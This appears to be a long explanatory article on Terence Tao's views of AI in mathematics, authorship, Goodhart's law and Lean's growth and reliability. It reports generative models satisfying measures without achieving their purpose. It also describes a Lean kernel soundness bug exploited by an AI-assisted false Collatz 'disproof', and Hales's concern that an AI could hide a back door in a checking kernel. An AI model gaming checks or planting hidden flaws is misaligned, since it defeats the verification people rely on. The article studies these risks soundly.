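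An AI's proof of a 90-year-old open problem in four days exceeded several of the limits Tao had described. In 2024 he had said that AI was no better than people at breaking a conjecture into easier pieces, and Hartnett reports that Tao thought it faltered at the frontier, where there was little published work to learn from. In March 2026, Klowden and Tao (2026) wrote in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* that deep conjectures were still out of reach of a fully autonomous AI, which remained true for about six months.

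Tao's bolder forecast of 2023 was therefore closer to what happened than his careful ones of 2024. He was still right to doubt that mathematics would soon be "solved". In his October slides, he notes that most problems at the frontier remain open even when people use enormous amounts of computing power on them.

### A proof can be correct and still hard to trust

A trustworthy co-author does correct work and can explain it. Lean can check that the work is correct, provided that someone has entered the right statement. Klowden and Tao give the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solutions in natural numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. The usual statement assumes that the natural numbers start at 1. If an AI allows zero, it can produce a formally verified proof that the theorem is false, since $0^n + 1^n = 1^n$.

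AI can also damage the sources it relies on. Klowden and Tao describe an effort, which Tao helped launch, to search the literature for forgotten solutions to problems listed on a website and post the findings there. The AI search tools then treated those posts as authoritative, which made it harder to find anything new.

Explaining a proof is harder to automate. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used several AI models to prove a breakdown result for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. They had the result on 15 August and a Lean verification a week later. They then worked around the clock to understand the proof, but were unhappy with the write-up they released in early September.

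Klowden and Tao had described such proofs in general terms that March. Experienced mathematicians judge an argument partly by its "smell", an early impression of whether its strategy is sensible and where the difficulty lies. A model trained only to pass a formal check might write "odorless" proofs, which are correct and look well written but give little insight. The Oxford computer scientist Leslie Ann Goldberg made the same distinction about a collection of OpenAI manuscripts. Goldberg (2026), in *Mathematics and AI*, predicted that the results would be true, but said it was not yet clear whether any of the proofs would lead to understanding.

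Tao's 2023 forecast came true for correctness, under the conditions he had attached to it. AI has done less well at explaining the work as a colleague would. At Harvard in November 2026, Tao said that AI still could not write a good textbook, according to FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics*.

### Who counts as the author?

Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, ran into the question of credit in ordinary research. He and his colleagues asked a Google system to prove a simple case of a conjecture in geometry. The proof showed them how the general argument should go, so they sketched it and had the system fill in the details. Vakil asked Quanta Magazine whether the idea belonged to the mathematicians or to the model.

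The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June 2026, states that credit and responsibility belong to humans and that mathematicians should not give them to automated systems. Tao called the declaration an excellent starting point. In his 2026 article he added that nobody should publish a result unless its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with proper attribution. By that standard an AI cannot be an author, regardless of what Tao meant by "co-author" in 2023.

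In March, Klowden and Tao had left the question more open. They asked whether citing the AI model is enough when its answer may draw on the work of hundreds or thousands of hidden contributors. OpenAI's announcement credits the Navier–Stokes proof to "an internal OpenAI system". *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, notes that Timothy Gowers has questioned a categorical human-only policy, although he also worries that mathematicians will lose expertise.

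Even if only humans can be authors, it can be unclear which humans deserve credit. According to Buckmaster's account, as summarised by Willison, a team at OpenAI was using a similar approach to a related problem. OpenAI offered to wait for him to publish, or to let him write a paper about its result. He says it would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for a competitor. Buckmaster also says he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the drafts he had put into its coding tool, and got no answer. OpenAI says that rumours of two solved Millennium problems, and a large improvement in its model, prompted it to start.

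### Why solved problems stopped being a good measure

Tao gave his main argument in a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026 and published it in August as *Mathematics in the age of AI*. He asked his audience to assume that AI would soon do a reasonable share of research mathematics, and then consider what mathematicians want.

Tao started from the obvious goal of solving as many open problems as possible, and kept finding it inadequate. Anyone who pursues only that goal will produce many false proofs, so somebody has to verify them. A verified proof may be one that nobody understands, so somebody has to explain it clearly. Other mathematicians then have to study the result, accept it and use it in their own work. Finally, over many years, they find the right version of the proof and put it into the textbooks. Tao considers this stage the slowest and the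 most valuable. AI also depends on it, because models learn from the theories that earlier mathematicians organized.

AI speeds up the first two stages most. Tao described this as a shift from proof scarcity to proof abundance, and expected proofs to pile up at every later stage. Referees, for example, are volunteers who could not cope with a large increase in papers, even correct and readable ones.

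Better writing by AI would solve only part of this, because Tao thinks a proof can be too polished. Human authors leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to slow down. Tao illustrated this with a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he had covered in frustrated notes when he was young. He learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers.

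While proofs were scarce, the number of solved problems was a good proxy for all this. Known methods usually failed on a hard problem, so whoever solved it had to find a new idea, which others then learned and taught. Tao cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable when people make it their target. He gives two reasons why AI is especially likely to have this effect. Generative models are designed to produce output that looks satisfactory, so they are good at finding ways to satisfy a measure without achieving what it is supposed to measure. AI companies also have a financial interest in achievements they can announce.

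On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao and 24 other Fields Medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but objected to companies using those problems as a benchmark. They wrote that solving problems was "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They warned that rushed announcements leave no time to isolate the new ideas or credit earlier work, and that AI's ideas would never fully develop unless mathematicians were willing to work on them.

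OpenAI had already said in its Navier–Stokes announcement that a major goal was to "empower scientists". It published the proof, with the write-up and the Lean version, three days after its agents found it. A company can speed up the first stages this way, but other mathematicians need time to study the result before they accept it.

The proxy argument can also be challenged. Sahai (2026), in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, a guest post on Tao's blog, says that AI systems already produce beautiful new ideas as well as impressive calculations. If so, a solved problem may still contain something worth learning, whoever solved it. There is at least one clear example, from October 2025, when a group of mathematicians had AlphaEvolve search for large values of a quantity connected with ways of shuffling cards. It wrote a program of about 50 lines, which shrank to about five when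 the number of cards was a power of two. By analysing the five lines, the group found high-dimensional cubes, which nobody had asked it to look for, inside a structure that people had studied for 50 years.

This weakens the claim that AI proofs provide no understanding. But five people had to study the program before anyone learned anything from it, which supports Tao's point about where the work lies. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving academic credit for that kind of work. A new and compelling "motivated explanation" would count roughly as a new proof has in the past.

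### Did he change his mind?

Some of his statements conflict. In 2024 he looked forward to proving thousands of theorems at a time, and to asking an AI whether something was true so that mathematicians could explore faster. Two years later he signed a declaration warning that mass-producing "true/false" statements could destroy fertile ground. He also said in 2024 that he was fine with leaving the checking to computers, but he now regards a verified proof as incomplete if no human can properly explain it.

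His new rule might even exclude a theorem that he presented in *Machine assisted proof* as a typical success for computers. According to the theorem, one can divide the numbers from 1 to 7,824 into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$, but one cannot do this for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. The original proof took up 200 terabytes. An expert could give a clear talk on how the search worked, but probably not on why the division becomes impossible at exactly 7,825. Tao's rule doesn't specify which of these talks would count as explaining the result.

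For the most part, though, his premises changed. He had assumed that AI would take over the tedious steps while people supplied the ideas, so somebody would understand every important proof. He had also assumed that mathematicians would choose the problems. By September 2026, neither assumption was reliably true. His *Math 2.0* lecture shows the shift. He had planned it more than a year earlier under the title "Machine Assisted Proof" and was due to give it in May. He gave it in October instead, and explained in a post also titled *Math 2.0* (2026) that recent events had led him to change it significantly.

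He has kept the older plan. "Math 2.0" is his name for a future in which AI helps sustain the mathematical community and its understanding. At Harvard he still wanted to apply one method to a thousand problems and see how often it worked, which he compared to testing a drug on a thousand patients instead of writing up single cases. He advised students to separate the skills they want to keep from those they are willing to lose. He uses AI for most of his own coding and literature searches but does the mathematics himself.

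## How far did he raise Lean's profile, and what do critics say?

Hartnett writes that by 2024 Tao had become the most prominent public voice for machine-assisted mathematics, a role Kevin Buzzard had held two years earlier. Tao had a bigger platform. He sat on President Biden's council of science advisers, co-chaired a working group on generative AI and gave two high-profile speeches that year. His contribution to Lean's growth is harder to determine, because Lean had other prominent supporters before him and AI companies took it up soon after he did.

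### Evidence for Tao's influence

The clearest evidence that Tao raised Lean's profile is that people joined his projects. Of the two best-known, ETP is better evidence that he brought in newcomers, because he announced it on his own blog and it attracted people with no graduate training in mathematics. He asked for help with PFR on a forum for Lean users, so many of the people who answered probably knew Lean already. Commelin said of PFR that a less famous organiser might not have had the same response, and this may also be true of ETP.

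The press also pays attention to Lean when Tao is involved. On 9 October 2026 he published a guest post by the mathematician Thomas Hales on whether Lean is reliable. Three days later the Chinese business site Huxiu covered it in *陶哲轩在“害怕”什么？* ("What is Terence Tao 'afraid' of?", 2026).

The available figures show that Lean is now large, but they don't isolate Tao's effect. In the guest post *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) put Mathlib at nearly 300,000 theorems, more than 100,000 definitions and 2.5 million lines of code, from over 700 contributors. According to June slides by Lean's developers (2026), Lean has more than 250,000 installations, and more than 9,000 code repositories depend on it. These are totals from a single year, so they can't show whether growth sped up after October 2023. The installation count also includes programmers, since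 Lean is a general programming language as well as a proof assistant.

Even with a good before-and-after comparison, it would be hard to separate the effect of Tao's publicity from that of better software, because the two arrived at about the same time. The Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, also started in 2023.

### What else made Lean popular?

Leonardo de Moura released Lean in 2013 while he was at Microsoft, and persuaded the company to make it open source. Its first user was Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University, who ran a seminar on it in 2015. For several years, according to the Simons Foundation, only one person besides de Moura was adding code to it. Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started Mathlib in 2017. According to a review on the blog Computational Complexity (2026), theorems formalized in one early version of Lean might break in the next, so people constantly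 had to repair the libraries. Tao arrived after most of this work. He could formalize PFR in three weeks partly because Mathlib already had most of the definitions he needed.

Tao was not the first Fields Medallist to draw attention to Lean. By the summer of 2021, Peter Scholze had asked Lean users to check one of his own proofs because he wanted to be sure it was correct. In one respect this was a better advertisement for Lean than PFR, because nobody seriously doubted the PFR proof and formalizing it turned up only small slips. Buzzard, meanwhile, was teaching university students to do their mathematics in Lean, and he persuaded Tao to try it, so some of Tao's influence is indirectly due to Buzzard.

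AI companies had their own reason to adopt Lean: it can check a model's attempted proofs without human graders. De Moura's *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* lists systems including ByteDance's Seed Prover and Harmonic's Aristotle, which reached silver- and gold-medal standard, respectively, at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Another company, Axiom, solved all 12 problems of that year's Putnam competition for undergraduates. Hales credits three formalizations completed in 2026 with making the method's potential widely known: sphere packing, the Navier–Stokes result and Fermat's Last Theorem. AI did much or all of the work on each, and Tao did not lead any of them.

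Tao probably mattered most in 2023 and 2024, when he could persuade mathematicians who thought formalization wasn't worth the effort. The AI companies would have made Lean famous by 2026 even without him.

### Harris: who controls the technology?

Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University, responded to Tao's article *Machine assisted proof* in his newsletter, Silicon Reckoner, shortly before the January 2025 issue of the Notices came out. He didn't deny that Tao had made "a pretty good case", but he objected to what Tao had left out.

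Tao had written that he saw no reason why computers would not take over pages of routine calculation "as technology advances". Harris thought this made the technology sound like a self-driving bulldozer, when companies and their investors decide what to build, and do so for profit. He argued that mathematicians who talk this way will find it harder to preserve the values of their profession, though he did not accuse Tao of having a corporate mindset.

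Harris also disliked Tao's term "project manager" for the person who splits a proof into small tasks. In a 2024 lecture in London, Tao had said that such projects separate conceptual skill from technical skill, and he hoped they would let the public take part in research, as amateurs do in astronomy. Harris saw a more troubling precedent in Gaspard de Prony, who organised the calculation of mathematical tables by giving workers repetitive additions and subtractions. De Prony marvelled that the least intelligent workers made the fewest errors. Harris pointed to historians who see automation as a way of moving control from workers to the machines' owners.

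Both men were partly right. The Equational Theories Project let amateurs contribute to research, but AI has since taken over many of the small tasks, making such projects more dependent on commercial models.

Harris's last objection was about energy, which the article didn't mention. He would require proposals to mechanize mathematics to carry an energy rating, like a new refrigerator, along with ratings for water use and carbon emissions. He thought public money spent on working out these figures would be much more useful than a rule that research papers must come with formal proofs. Tao had acknowledged in London that current models use a lot of energy and that universities can't compete with private companies. He proposed publicly funded research into smaller models that a laboratory could run on its own computer. Tao has since moved closer to Harris on the companies' motives, most clearly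 in the declaration he and the other Fields Medallists published in September 2026.

People in the AI industry attacked the same article for being too cautious. Christian Szegedy of xAI, who expected a superhuman AI mathematician by 2026, had concluded after a long talk with Tao that Tao was out of touch with what was coming. Szegedy was closer to the truth about the speed of progress than Tao's article was.

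### Can mathematicians rely on Lean when AI writes the proofs?

Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, and then wanted a formal proof to convince everyone that he was right. The formal proof took about 20 years of human work.

Hales begins with Lean's foundations. Most mathematicians learn set theory as the basis of their subject, while Lean uses type theory, which avoids paradoxes by treating the expressions that cause them as syntax errors. Hales cites a 1997 paper in which Benjamin Werner shows that type theory of Lean's kind can express ordinary set theory. Werner also shows that set theory can express a version of this type theory if one adds inaccessible cardinals, which are very large infinite sets whose existence the usual axioms can't prove. A mathematician who trusts set theory with that addition therefore has little reason to distrust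 the theory behind Lean.

In 2024 Tao thought it unlikely that a hidden bug in a checker would let a false result through, but in July 2026 one did. The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the conjecture, written with AI assistance, that contained no `sorry` and that Lean accepted.

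*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) attributes the bug to a missing check. When one data type is nested inside another, the kernel builds an auxiliary version of it. If the definition had a parameter that its fields never mentioned, the parameter was left out of the auxiliary version and the kernel never examined it. A malformed expression there could make the kernel accept a proof of "False", from which any statement follows. Lean's ordinary input system would have caught the expression, but the disproof used code that sent the definition straight to the kernel. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the problem to a short example, and the developers pushed a fix an hour after the report.

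A few days earlier that month, the developers had fixed another such bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release notes for Lean (2026).

The Collatz file also passed an older version of nanoda, an independently written kernel that people use as a second opinion. That version had a different bug, which nanoda's developer had fixed a week before. De Moura took this as support for using several kernels, since a false proof had to exploit two unrelated errors to pass both. Lawrence Paulson, a developer of the rival proof assistant Isabelle, was less impressed. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main kernel missed. He thinks Lean puts too much into its kernel, and blames its practice of storing every proof in full so that others can recheck it. He also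 admits that Isabelle has had bugs of this kind.

Lean's developers responded by adding more kernels. In October, de Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean came with four besides the official one, and that a single command would check a project with all of them. One of the four, con-leche, has a formal proof of consistency, which rules out programming mistakes in the checking code itself. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still contain a bug, so Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, a language with a different compiler, and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm.

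But Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof, under Breitner's close supervision. Hales had raised this kind of worry a week earlier when, according to Huxiu, he asked how anyone could show that an AI searching the kernel for bugs had not left a hidden flaw or back door in it. The new kernels reduce this risk but don't remove it. The official kernel checks con-leche's proof, so the argument is slightly circular, but a false theorem would now have to get past five programs, including some that people wrote independently.

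For most readers of AI proofs, the more common problem is that the theorem in the code differs from the one in the paper. OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard reports in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his Xena blog, that for about 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI supplied the code alongside the papers and never claimed that it stated their main theorems.

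Even an expert may find a formal statement hard to check. Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. To know what the formal version means, a reader has to trust about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it. This is reasonable evidence, because a wrong definition would probably make such a theorem false, but it is weaker than a human check.

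The written proof can differ from the formal one too. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that OpenAI's Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to its written proof. They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and they rank this problem as far harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a problem no program can solve in general. Lean has checked a proof of the Navier–Stokes theorem, so the theorem itself is not in doubt, but a reader can't assume that the written argument is correct.

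### Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines

Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much AI can now formalize, and why some experts want it to slow down. The run began on 7 August 2026 and reached the theorem on 17 August. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code, or 10.5 million without generated boilerplate. People wrote only one line of the Lean, the statement of the goal.

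The agents succeeded only when they worked much as Tao's volunteers had. Anthropic reports that in the first attempts they lost track of the project and stopped cooperating. They then moved to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia had built. It kept a graph of which theorems depended on which, like a blueprint, and the agents used the graph to choose what to prove next. Before an agent tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true, which caught several false ones.

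Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile the result. He wrote in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that it compiled and passed the checks on a 96-core machine Anthropic lent him. Compiling it took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib. He was enthusiastic about the achievement, but thought it showed "essentially nothing" about Fermat's Last Theorem, which he had already been 99.9% sure was true. He was excited that AI might soon check current research in the same way and expose arguments that rely on results "known to the experts".

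The sphere-packing project had already shown what can go wrong with AI-assisted formalization. In March 2024 Sidharth Hariharan and Maryna Viazovska began to formalize her proof of the best way to pack spheres in eight dimensions. In February 2026 Math Inc. finished the formalization with its agent Gauss. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues call this a significant milestone and a unique collaboration in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (2026), though one of them works at Math Inc. Avigad had earlier been more critical in *Mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026), where he recalled that Hariharan had come to his office looking pale after learning of the company's plan. He used a colleague's phrase, "drive-by proving", and called the formalization on its own "close to worthless" because nobody had doubted Viazovska's result.

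About a week after the eight-dimensional announcement, Math Inc. announced a formal proof for 24 dimensions. It had about 500,000 lines, which pruning later cut to about 200,000. If the Fermat proof shrank in the same proportion, it would still have about 5.2 million lines, twice as many as Mathlib. Shorter code also isn't necessarily usable. The original team tried to clean up what Gauss had written for eight dimensions, then decided it was easier to start again, still with a lot of help from AI.

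In September the mathematician Jared Lichtman launched a project to translate "all known math into formal code". Five weeks later Avigad, Buzzard, Commelin and four other leading formalizers published a warning against doing this as fast as possible. Two of those four, Rémy Degenne and Kim Morrison, had worked on PFR with Tao. Avigad and colleagues argue that when a theorem is already secure, a formal proof is valuable only if people use it to generalise the result, connect it with other subjects or find better definitions. They warn that a library nobody uses would waste millions of dollars, and could also discourage good research and make it hard to try again.

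They do not oppose AI or large-scale formalization. They want a coordinated effort to build one high-quality library that both mathematicians and AI systems can use, and they invite the companies to work with researchers on it. They cite OpenAI's work on the unit distance conjecture and Anthropic's on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function as good examples, because other mathematicians built on both.

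Buzzard's comments on the Fermat code seem to conflict. He told Anthropic that such AI-written code was now "robust enough to be built upon", but a few weeks later he and the other six wrote that it probably had little ongoing value. The first remark may mean only that the agents could safely build thousands of their own theorems on one another, not that people would want to build on them. Anthropic acknowledges that the code is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. On Tao's scale of quality, it is closest to a "bare proof".

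The best argument for formalizing quickly applies to new results. Anthropic expects AI to produce proofs faster than people can referee them, and thinks formal checking may be the only feasible way to keep up. The seven formalizers partly agree. They say the Lean check played a key role in settling whether the Navier–Stokes proof was correct, since the written version is mostly incomprehensible. Their objection is stronger for old theorems, where a rushed formalization adds little certainty and somebody may have to redo it. Buzzard is still formalizing a more modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, adding the number theory it needs to Mathlib and writing a guide for exploring the argument.
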